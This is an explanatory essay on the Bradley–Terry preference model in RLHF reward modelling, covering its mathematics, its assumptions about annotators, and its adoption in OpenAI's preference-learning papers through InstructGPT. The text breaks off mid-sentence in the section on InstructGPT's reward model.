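# Why language model alignment defaults to the Bradley–Terry preference model

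## How comparisons between answers become a training signal

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical formula for predicting which of two things will win a comparison. Each thing has a score, and the difference between the two scores determines the probability that one beats the other. Statisticians used it to compare chess players and foods long before anyone applied it to the output of computers. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most preference training of language models now relies on the model.

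A language model begins as a network that predicts the next word of a text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the name George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Alignment here means changing such a network so that its answers fit what people want from it. Nobody has an equation for a helpful answer, so developers cannot program that goal directly. Instead, they can show people some answers and record which ones they like.

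### Why developers ask for comparisons

Comparisons are usually recorded as preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one that a judge preferred. The label is relative, since the judge picks the better answer even when both are correct or both are wrong.

Asking people to compare answers avoids a problem with ratings, which is that people use rating scales differently. On a scale from 1 to 5, a strict judge's 3 may express the same opinion as a generous judge's 4, so an average over judges mixes the quality of the answer with the habits of whoever rated it. The same two judges can still pick the same winner when they compare two answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human judgements of short video clips. They said they collected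 comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent in comparing clips than in scoring them.

Two later studies found that people agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), experts judged 150 Chinese paintings by both methods, with the same five experts covering all the paintings of a given type. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. Each expert had made far more comparisons than ratings, which might have explained the gap, but it remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), the eight participants also agreed more when they compared captions than when they rated them, and comparing was quicker. Both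 studies used images, so they support the general point about raters but don't show how large the advantage is for text.

However, comparisons give scores only in arbitrary units. The painting experts' choices gave a dependable order, but Zhao and colleagues needed the ratings to tie that order to a scale on which a 4 has a fixed meaning.

Comparisons also seem to make a reward model easier to fit on some tasks, even without human judges. Christiano and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which a program supplied the true reward for each clip, which removed human inconsistency. On the robot tasks, learning to predict comparisons worked much better than learning to predict the rewards, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On the Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

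Judges can also report how strongly they prefer an answer. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. According to Lambert, developers then trained only on which answer the judge preferred, not on how strong the preference was.

### The three stages of RLHF

Preference pairs enter language model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT using the standard recipe, which has three stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, people write examples of good answers and the developers train the language model to imitate them. Second, in reward modelling, the language model generates several answers to each prompt and judges compare them. The developers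 use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Third, in policy training, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. At this stage researchers call the language model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from the fine-tuned model, which limits how much it exploits errors in the reward model.

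Developers train a reward model because reinforcement learning needs feedback on more attempts than people can practically judge. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a learned reward model cut the amount of human interaction by a factor of roughly 1,000; their contractors spent between 30 minutes and five hours on a task, at three to five seconds per comparison. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers without a person reading them. Developers then train the policy on these scores rather than directly on the judges' choices, so anything lost or distorted in turning choices into scores also affects the policy.

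Lambert describes RLHF as now only one part of what developers do after the initial training, along with reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Comparisons mainly help with qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and tact.

### From two scores to a probability

The Bradley–Terry model supplies the step from choices to scores. In its older form each item i has a strength p_i, which must be positive, and the probability that i wins against j is its share of the combined strength:

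P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. An item of strength 300 beats one of strength 100 just as often, because the probability of winning depends only on the ratio of the two strengths.

Reward models use a second form. A neural network most naturally gives out a number that can be negative as well as positive, so developers write each strength as p_i = e^(r_i), where the score r_i can be any number at all. The formula becomes

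P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

Dividing the top and the bottom by e^(r_i) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The two forms are the same model in different units. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap widens. The gap also has an exact reading: it is the logarithm of the odds that a judge will prefer the first answer.

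The modern use differs from the classical one in how it obtains scores. A statistician rating chess players estimates a separate number for each player from that player's games. A reward model instead computes the score from the text of the prompt and the answer, usually through a small extra layer on top of a language model, so it can score an answer that nobody has compared with another.

### The loss on a single pair

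To train the reward model, developers need a measure of how badly its scores fit a given judgement. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the judge actually made:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a reward model gives one answer a score of 2.0 and another a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first answer about 82% of the time. If the judge does, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the judge prefers the other answer, which had a predicted probability of about 0.18, the loss is about 1.70.

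Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each judgement pushes on the gap, and the strength of the push is one minus the predicted probability of the judge's choice. In the example, a judge who agrees with the prediction widens the gap with a push of 0.18, and a judge who disagrees narrows it with a push of 0.82. If 82 of 100 judges prefer the first answer, these pushes cancel at a gap of about 1.5. Many yes-or-no choices can therefore produce a graded score, even though no judge said how much better one answer was.

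If every judge picks the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, so no finite gap minimises it. When the model strongly favours one answer and a judge clicks on the other by accident, the loss is roughly as large as the gap, so a few mistakes can shift the scores a lot. Christiano and colleagues limited this effect by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, no choice has a probability below 0.05, and the loss on a single pair cannot exceed about 3.

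Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 12.0 and 10.5. The gap is still 1.5, so the probability and both possible losses stay the same, and the data fit both sets of scores equally well. Statisticians call this shift invariance. It means that a score of zero has no inherent meaning, so developers have to set the zero point by convention. Before policy training, for example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by their labellers had an average score of zero.

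Judges compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt, such as 10 for one and −3 for another, does not change the loss. The comparisons therefore give no evidence that a poem scored 2.0 is better than a piece of code scored 1.0. Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. If two answers to the same prompt score 2.0 and 0.5, doubling the scores to 4.0 and 1.0 raises the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first answer from 0.82 to 0.95.

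### Chess players and roast pork

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 as a way of rating chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others, which made a plain count of wins unfair. Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928* that Zermelo looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over a set of comparisons is the same calculation. Zermelo also faced an equivalent of the missing zero point, because multiplying all the strengths by the same constant doesn't change any prediction. In the worked example, the New York tournament of 1924, the strengths add up to 100 by convention.

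Hardly anyone noticed Zermelo's paper, and the field lay mostly dormant for about 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of his work. The idea returned to chess through Arpad Elo, whose closely related rating system American players adopted in the early 1960s and the World Chess Federation about a decade later. On the modern Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the gap of 1.5 in the example above would be a lead of about 260 points. After each game, the system changes a player's rating in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the expected one. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss changes a reward model's scores in the same way.

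Bradley and Terry came to the formula through taste tests and similar experiments, according to Bradley (1982), *Paired Comparisons*. Such experiments have no natural measuring scale, and tasters tire if they have to consider many samples at once. In one of the 1952 examples, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three different diets. Each judge compared every pair of diets five times, so each diet had ten chances to win with each judge. The first judge preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons. The second judge preferred it in seven, more often than either of the other diets. Pooling the two judges' choices gives the diets strengths of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, which ranks the second diet first. This ranking describes neither judge well. In Bradley's statistical test, most of the effect in the data came from the disagreement between the judges.

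The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed an alternative to the Bradley–Terry formula in 1927, using the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution in place of the logistic one. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note that in practice the two usually fit data about equally well. They also collect some two dozen arguments that lead to the Bradley–Terry formula, including a derivation from assumptions about how people choose. This leaves open why Bradley–Terry became the default for training language models when other formulas could do the job, and what a reward model's score means when its zero point is arbitrary and the judges behind it may have wanted different things.

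## The assumptions that turn choices into scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single number and uses these numbers to calculate the probability that a person prefers one answer to another. This works only if people's choices follow a fairly strict pattern, which two classic derivations of the formula describe. One starts from a rule about how choice probabilities change when some options are removed. The other starts from fixed scores that people perceive with random error, and the distribution of that error determines whether the result is the Bradley–Terry model or Thurstone's.

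### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the rule in 1959. Suppose that a person who can have coffee, tea or milk chooses coffee 50% of the time, tea 25% and milk 25%. If the milk runs out, Luce's choice axiom implies that the person will choose coffee two times in three, because coffee was twice as popular as tea before and has to stay so. In symbols, let P_T(i) be the probability of choosing item i from the full set T. The probability of choosing it from a smaller set S is then

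P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σ P_T(k), where the sum runs over every item k in S

The Bradley–Terry formula follows in two steps, which Hamilton and colleagues set out. First, give each item a strength p_i equal to P_T(i) times any positive constant. The constant appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels, and the probability of choosing i from S is p_i divided by the total strength of the items in S. Second, let S contain only i and j:

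P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Luce's rule was also the original reason for using the Bradley–Terry formula in RLHF. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that Christiano and colleagues understood their model as a special case of Luce's rule.

The axiom is less plausible when some options are nearly identical. For example, a traveller might take the car and a red bus equally often. If the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in its paint, a traveller who doesn't care about colour should still take the car half the time. But the axiom requires the car and the red bus to stay equally likely, and the two buses are equally attractive, so the car's share falls to a third. In the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note this well-known problem and add that researchers often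 keep the assumption because it makes the mathematics manageable.

Language models often produce near-copies too, such as answers to one prompt that differ by only a few words. Preference pairs avoid the worst of the problem because each choice has only two options. The traveller is indifferent between the car and either bus, and between the two buses, so three equal strengths describe all of those choices correctly.

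### Fixed scores and noisy impressions

Thurstone's approach describes how a person might compare two items. Each item i has a fixed score r_i, and the person's impression of it equals that score plus random noise. The person chooses the item with the higher impression. Turning this into a formula requires choosing a distribution for the noise.

The Bradley–Terry formula results if each item's noise is independent and follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell shape with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that Gumbel noise is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The impression of item i is therefore below x with probability exp(−p_i e^(−x)), where p_i = e^(r_i) as before.

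The next step is easier to follow with a change of scale. Let t = e^(−x), so that a higher impression corresponds to a smaller t. On this scale, item i behaves like an alarm clock that goes off at random at an average rate of p_i, and the chance that it is still silent at time t is e^(−p_i t). The item with the higher impression is the one whose clock rings first. To find the probability that i rings before j, multiply the chance that i rings at time t by the chance that j is still silent, and add up over all times:

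P(i beats j) = ∫ p_i e^(−p_i t) · e^(−p_j t) dt = p_i / (p_i + p_j), with t running from 0 to infinity

An item with three times the strength has a clock that rings three times as fast, so it wins three races in four.

The person chooses i whenever the noise on j exceeds the noise on i by less than the score gap r_i − r_j. Since this happens with probability σ(r_i − r_j), the difference between two independent Gumbel noises must follow the logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is σ.

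Gumbel noise has a psychological interpretation. Suppose an annotator's impression of an answer is built from many small, independent signals. If the annotator weighs up everything in the answer and averages the signals, the noise will be close to normal. If the annotator reacts to the most striking feature, so that the strongest signal determines the impression, the noise will be close to Gumbel for many common kinds of signal, as Hamilton and colleagues explain. Researchers can use either noise model without believing that people literally judge text this way.

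*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a second argument for Gumbel noise. Someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and later between ten identical copies of each. It seems reasonable for the chance of choosing coffee to be the same both times. Yellott proved that if people choose by comparing independent noisy impressions, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for any number of copies. This requirement is weaker than Luce's axiom, but it implies the axiom when combined with the assumption that people choose this way.

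Data on pairs cannot confirm that the noise is Gumbel. Yellott showed that for some other distributions, though implausible as theories of behaviour, the difference between two independent draws is also logistic, so they give exactly the same probabilities for every pair. Only choices among three or more items can identify the Gumbel distribution. Even a perfect fit to millions of preference pairs would therefore support the Bradley–Terry formula without showing how judges arrive at their choices.

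Pairs also conceal any noise that affects both items equally, such as a judge's generous mood, because it cancels out of the comparison.

### Gaussian noise and Thurstone's model

Thurstone used normal, or Gaussian, noise. The difference between two independent normal noises is itself normal, and one can choose the units of the scores so that this difference has a variance of 1. The probability then becomes

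P(i beats j) = Φ(r_i − r_j)

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. Everything else in the model stays the same, including the arbitrary zero point. Only the S-shaped curve has changed.

A fair comparison gives both models the same facts and checks what each predicts about a new pair. Suppose judges prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C. Multiplying them gives odds of 28 to 3 for A over C, or 90.3%. In Thurstone's model, the 80% corresponds to a score gap of 0.842 and the 70% to a gap of 0.524. Adding them gives a gap of 1.366 between A and C, or 91.4%. The table adds two other chains, one with weak preferences and one with strong ones.

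| A over B | B over C | A over C, Bradley–Terry | A over C, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| 80% | 70% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.72% | 99.95% |

A researcher would need roughly 3,000 judgements of A against C to tell 90.3% from 91.4%, even if they knew the other two probabilities exactly. With that many judgements, the difference is about twice the sampling error. Preference datasets for language models usually have one judgement per pair.

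Yellott reports that Luce's 1959 book already had a table of nearly identical predictions from the two models. In 1969 Richard Dawkins proposed a third model, based on thresholds, which predicts 88.0% for the same chain. All three models fitted Dawkins's data very well. Thurstone had regarded the normal distribution as provisional and suggested that other shapes "might be tried".

There is so little evidence to separate the models that researchers can choose between them for convenience. The logistic function has a simple formula, while Φ is an integral that computers have to approximate. The Bradley–Terry loss also has the simple slope described earlier, and machine learning software already uses it as the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. Hamilton and colleagues list basic requirements for a formula that turns two positive strengths into a probability, such as giving one half when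 the strengths are equal. They find that the simplest formula that meets these requirements is the Bradley–Terry formula, p_i / (p_i + p_j), which uses one addition and one division.

The one practical difference between the models is how heavily they penalize unexpected choices. If a judge prefers C to A in the last row of the table, the loss is about 5.9 under Bradley–Terry and about 7.6 under Thurstone. As the gap between two scores grows, the loss from an unexpected choice rises in proportion to the gap under Bradley–Terry, but roughly with its square under Thurstone. A judge who carelessly picks the much lower-scoring item therefore distorts the scores more under Thurstone's model, which assumes Gaussian noise. This is a modest reason to prefer Bradley–Terry's logistic curve when labels contain mistakes, though it has nothing to do with how people form preferences.

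### Odds multiply along a chain

The calculation for A, B and C used a property that every Bradley–Terry model has:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

The multiplication rule holds in the Bradley–Terry model because the odds of A over B are p_A / p_B and the odds of B over C are p_B / p_C. Multiplying them cancels p_B and leaves p_A / p_C, the odds of A over C. The rule also implies the model. If the odds multiply this way for every three items, one can choose any item as a reference and define each item's strength as its odds against that reference. The odds of i over j are then p_i / p_j, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good proposed the multiplication rule as a starting point for the model in 1955.

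The odds rule is much stricter than transitivity. If most judges prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, transitivity requires only that most prefer A to C, so any figure above 50% would do in the example. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two percentages, which means at least 80%. Fang and colleagues note that this condition holds for a family of models based on score differences, including Thurstone's. The odds rule requires 90.3%. If the true figure were 82%, the preferences would be transitive in both senses, but the Bradley–Terry model could not match all three percentages.

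The Bradley–Terry model is strict because it describes many probabilities with few numbers. Ten answers to a prompt form 45 pairs, and each pair could have its own probability. The model gives each answer a score, and only the differences between scores matter, so nine numbers determine all 45 probabilities. This is useful when data are scarce, because judgements about some pairs help to predict others, but the model cannot represent most possible combinations of the 45 probabilities.

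In a Bradley–Terry model, circular preferences can arise by chance, but the model cannot represent a real tendency to go round in one direction, as in rock, paper, scissors. The probability that three separate judgements favour A over B, B over C and C over A always equals the probability of the reverse circle. With the numbers above, each is about 5.4%.

### What the formula assumes about annotators

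Luce and Thurstone had in mind a person choosing repeatedly among the same few items. In RLHF, a developer instead sends each pair of answers to one of many paid annotators to judge. Sun and colleagues observed that the early RLHF papers had not explained what the Bradley–Terry formula means in this setting. They identified three assumptions that imply it: each answer has a fixed utility, annotators are deterministic but biased, and the differences between their biases follow a logistic distribution.

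One assumption is that each answer to a prompt has a true score, called its utility, which is the same for every annotator. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job, and one answer is cautious and the other bold. An annotator who values security and one who values adventure may prefer different answers. Under this assumption, they are deviating in different directions from the same standard rather than applying two legitimate ones.

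Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each answer and chooses the answer with the higher total. Annotator A prefers y_1 to y_2 when

r_1 + b(y_1, A) > r_2 + b(y_2, A)

where r_1 and r_2 are the utilities and b is the bias. Nothing in this step is random. An annotator who saw the same pair again next week would make the same choice, and the labels vary only because different annotators see different pairs. A real annotator may get tired, misread an answer or click on the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming that people sometimes answer at random, which is a departure from this assumption.

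Sun and colleagues' last assumption is that the difference between an annotator's biases towards the two answers follows the standard logistic distribution, independently and with the same spread for every pair. In the earlier example, the two answers had scores of 2.0 and 0.5. An annotator chooses the lower-scoring answer only if their biases favour it by more than 1.5, which is true of about 18% of annotators under the logistic distribution. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives Thurstone's model again.

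This is the assumption that annotators are most likely to break in ordinary work. Someone who likes long answers will bring that taste to every pair, so their biases are not independent across pairs. The spread of opinion also varies between tasks. If two copies of an essay differ only by a single spelling mistake, an annotator's feelings about the style apply equally to both and cancel out, so almost everyone will choose the clean copy. The model can represent near-unanimity only as a large gap in utility, even though a spelling mistake hardly matters. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how consistently people agree on a pair, which can differ from how much better they think one answer is. A population divided into camps with opposite tastes also breaks the assumption, because its biases cluster at two extremes.

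Assuming that the bias differences are independent logistic variables also fails with three or more answers. The difference between the first and third answers must equal the difference between the first and second plus the difference between the second and third, but the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Sun and colleagues resolve this by giving each answer its own independent Gumbel bias, with the same spread for all answers. Differences that share an answer are then not independent, so they can add up correctly while each remains logistic.

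Sun and colleagues add that the formula can also be derived by assuming that the randomness lies in the act of judging instead of in differences between people. A score gap of 1.5 may mean that 82% of annotators consistently prefer the first answer, or that every annotator wavers and chooses it 82% of the time. One judgement per pair cannot distinguish these cases, even though only the first includes a minority with a stable preference for the other answer.

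### Too few comparisons to rank the answers

Even if all the assumptions hold, the classical Bradley–Terry model needs on the order of N log N comparisons to estimate N separate scores from randomly chosen pairs. Sun and colleagues explain this figure intuitively by noting that a standard sorting method needs about that many comparisons to order N items, even when every comparison is correct. The estimation method they cited needed more, on the order of N (log N)³. The survey by Fang and colleagues includes later proofs that N log N is enough for ordinary maximum likelihood, the method Zermelo used.

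Reward modelling datasets have far fewer comparisons than that. HH-RLHF, a public dataset of judgements about helpful and harmless answers, has about 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 answers, so each answer appears about once. For 320,000 answers, N log N is about 4 million, roughly 25 times the number of comparisons in the dataset, although the theory gives only the order of growth and not an exact requirement. Public leaderboards that rank chatbots have many more comparisons per model. One dataset that the survey lists has 136,000 comparisons of 53 models.

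The shortage is worse than the ratio suggests, because an answer that appears only once has either won or lost every comparison it was in. Fang and colleagues point out that the best-fitting score for an item that always wins is infinite. The dataset also has no chain of comparisons connecting the winner of one pair to the winner of another. Estimating 320,000 separate scores would therefore produce no usable ranking.

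### Predicting scores from the text

Reward models avoid the problem because they compute every score from features of the text, using the same rule. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to Springall's 1973 work, which expressed each item's score as a weighted sum of its features. A sports analyst might similarly predict a new team's strength from its players before it has played a match.

Suppose that each answer has a list of features ψ and that its score is r = w · ψ, where w is a list of weights and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

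P(y_1 beats y_2) = σ(w · ψ_1 − w · ψ_2) = σ(w · (ψ_1 − ψ_2))

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the differences between the two answers' features as its inputs. Suppose the features are accuracy and wordiness, both between 0 and 1, with weights of 4 and −1. The first answer has an accuracy of 0.9 and a wordiness of 0.8, and the second has 0.4 and 0.2. The differences are 0.5 and 0.6, so the score gap is 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.4, and the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first answer about 80% of the time.

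The number of unknowns has fallen from one per answer to one per feature. Every comparison in the dataset now provides evidence about the same two weights, whichever prompt it came from, so it no longer matters that the pairs are separate from one another. However, the features need to capture what judges care about. If judges prefer funny answers and no feature measures humour, more comparisons will not fix the omission.

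In a modern reward model, the features are an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and the answer. A neural network replaces the weighted sum, so the score can depend on combinations of features. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the gap between their scores because the same network scores both.

### When the scores converge on the truth

Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true scores, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows. The established theory of logistic regression with a fixed set of features did not cover this case. With more comparisons, the network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and the gaps between its scores approach the true gaps over most of the range of embeddings. The result holds even if no answer appears in more than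 one comparison.

The proof depends on several conditions:

- The embedding is fixed and known in advance, and the true score depends on an answer only through its embedding.
- The true score is a smooth function of the embedding, so similar embeddings have similar scores.
- The network has limits on the size and number of its weights, and its depth and width grow suitably with the amount of data.
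- Training brings the loss close to the lowest value that such a network could reach.
- Judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

The theorem assumes that the scores exist and that people choose according to the formula, so it cannot be evidence for the formula. It shows that developers can recover the scores from sparse data when those assumptions hold. The theorem also assumes a fixed embedding, but developers often adjust the whole language model during reward training, which changes the embedding. If the data compare only answers to the same prompt, the result covers only differences in score between such answers.

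The guaranteed speed of convergence depends heavily on d, the number of values in the embedding. If the true score has two degrees of smoothness (roughly, bounded curvature) and near-certain pairs are rare, which helps, the bound on the prediction error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. With an embedding of four numbers, halving the bound takes four times as much data. With 1,000 numbers, which is not unusual for a language model, it takes about 10^75 times as much. Real reward models evidently learn faster than that, perhaps because people's preferences depend on far fewer than 1,000 aspects of a text. The theorem shows that the method is sound in the limit, but it gives almost no indication of whether 160,000 comparisons are enough.

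The result has a practical implication for choosing pairs. When judges are nearly unanimous, a tiny error in the probability becomes a large error in the score gap. Moving from 50% to 50.5% changes the gap by 0.02, while moving from 99% to 99.5% changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers of fairly similar quality, which gives more precise information about the size of the gap, but annotators often get such pairs wrong. In one of the paper's calculations, annotators choose the truly better answer only 67% of the time when the true scores of a single language model's answers have a variance of 1, and 84% of the time when the variance is 10.

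## How InstructGPT, Gemma and Gemini train reward models on comparisons

OpenAI researchers brought the Bradley–Terry formula into language model training through four papers between 2017 and 2022, the first written with DeepMind. Google later used the formula for Gemma, its family of open models, and identified it as Bradley–Terry in the technical report. The developers give many reasons in these documents for asking people to compare answers, but very few for choosing this formula.

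### From robot clips to written answers

Christiano and colleagues wanted a reward for every moment of a simulated robot's movement, but their judges compared whole clips lasting one or two seconds. They therefore scored each clip by adding up the predicted rewards within it. They described the result as following the Bradley–Terry model and as a special case of the Luce–Shepard rule, another name for Luce's rule. They compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess but offered no further argument for the formula.

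Adding up rewards assumes that the same advantage per frame produces a stronger preference in longer clips. If one clip is better by 0.15 in each of ten frames, the gap is 1.5, and the model predicts that a judge will prefer it 82% of the time. With twenty such frames, the gap is 3.0 and the prediction is 95%. The reward models in the later language papers avoid this assumption by giving one score to a whole answer.

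Christiano and colleagues let judges call two clips equal, counted such a tie as half a win for each clip, and left out pairs that the judge could not compare.

They changed the formula only by assuming that 10% of answers are random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is obviously better, whereas the plain formula predicts that mistakes vanish as the gap between the clips grows. They report that early experiments favoured this change. They then tested six variations of the method, such as using one reward model instead of the average of several, or collecting comparisons only at the start of training. None of the six removed the allowance for random answers or replaced the logistic curve.

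Many of the experiments used a simulated judge that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, which contradicts the Bradley–Terry assumption that close pairs produce split choices. Training still worked, and on the robot tasks, 1,400 of these labels gave slightly better results than training on the true reward. A policy trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can therefore do well even when the choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so good results are weak evidence that human choices follow them.

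Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the approach to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. At first they asked labellers to rate each text from 1 to 10, which can give more information per label than choosing between texts, but they gave this up for practical reasons. Good labellers often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert ratings from one labeller's scale to another's. If most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks by always answering in that range. Ratings also drifted during training because labellers adjusted their standards as the model's texts changed. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as ratings.

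The labellers instead picked the best of four texts, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The reward model's predicted probability that a labeller would pick text b was

P(b is best) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

This is Luce's rule for four options, and with two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry formula. Ziegler and colleagues don't mention Luce, Bradley or Terry, and say only that they follow Christiano and colleagues in asking people to pick the best response.

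Choosing among four texts raises the problem of the red and blue buses again. Suppose labellers see one cautious answer and three nearly identical bold ones, and half of them prefer caution while the other half prefer boldness. The cautious answer gets half of the choices, and each bold answer gets a sixth. The formula therefore treats the cautious answer as three times as strong as each bold one and predicts that it would win 75% of direct comparisons with a bold answer, when it would actually win 50%. All four texts often came from the same language model, so near-copies were realistically possible.

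Ziegler and colleagues had a larger problem with their labels. Two of the researchers picked the same best text only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, and agreement involving the hired labellers ranged from 38% to 46%. Their summarization models mostly copied, taking 71% of the sentences in summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in summaries of news articles straight from the source. Labellers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copied text because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Changing the preference formula would not have fixed this, since the labels themselves rewarded copying. The researchers concluded that data quality limited their results.

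The next team, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), therefore collected data differently for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They sent comparisons to labellers in large batches, gave them regular feedback and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Each comparison was between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement.

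Stiennon and colleagues also returned to pairwise comparisons and used exactly the Bradley–Terry loss. They describe the reward model as predicting the log odds that a summary is the better one. They trace the approach to learning to rank, a branch of machine learning that trains search engines to order results using people's explicit judgements or their clicks. Their methods section presents the loss without comparing it with alternatives. They used seven-point ratings to evaluate the finished models, not to train the reward model.

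The results were good enough to establish the method. Labellers preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The models had also learned to write longer summaries, which accounts for some of the improvement. Controlling for length lowered the preference for their summaries by about five percentage points.

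The table sets these papers beside the InstructGPT paper, which followed in 2022.

| Paper | What a judge did | Formula for the choice | Where the formula came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Compared two clips | Bradley–Terry, with 10% random answers | Bradley–Terry, the Luce–Shepard rule and Elo |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Picked the best of four texts | Luce's rule | Christiano and colleagues' approach |
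| Stiennon and colleagues | Compared two summaries | Bradley–Terry | Learning to rank |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranked four to nine answers | Bradley–Terry on every pair | Stiennon and colleagues |

Paul Christiano is an author of all four papers, and several other researchers worked on more than one. The team most likely kept using the formula because it worked, and spent its effort on the labels, which were clearly causing trouble. This is an inference from what they published, and they may have tried other formulas without reporting it.

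### Building InstructGPT's reward model

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The contractors had to pass a screening test that measured how well they recognised sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers' own. Of the 19 who later answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

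The training set for InstructGPT's reward model had 33,207 prompts. Labellers wrote 6,623 of them, and 26,584 came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. The researchers put all of each customer's prompts in either the training set or the validation set, so that they could test the reward model on customers whose prompts weren't in its training data. More than 96% of the text was in English.

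For each prompt, the language model generated between four and nine answers. A labeller first rated each answer from 1 to 7 and flagged problems such as violent content or made-up facts, then ranked all the answers from best to worst. The instructions encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. For the training data, labellers were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed this priority for the final evaluation, so the reward model learned a somewhat different standard from the one they used to judge the results.

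The reward model's loss uses only the rankings. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The whole training set contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers removed ties. They say they collected rankings to get comparisons faster.

The InstructGPT team at first shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them as separate examples. The reward model overfitted after a single pass: it learned the peculiarities of the training answers and became worse at predicting new judgements. An answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model was updated on the same text eight times. Some pairs were also redundant, because if a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C.

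The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example. The network scores each of the nine answers once, and the loss then averages over the 36 pairs:

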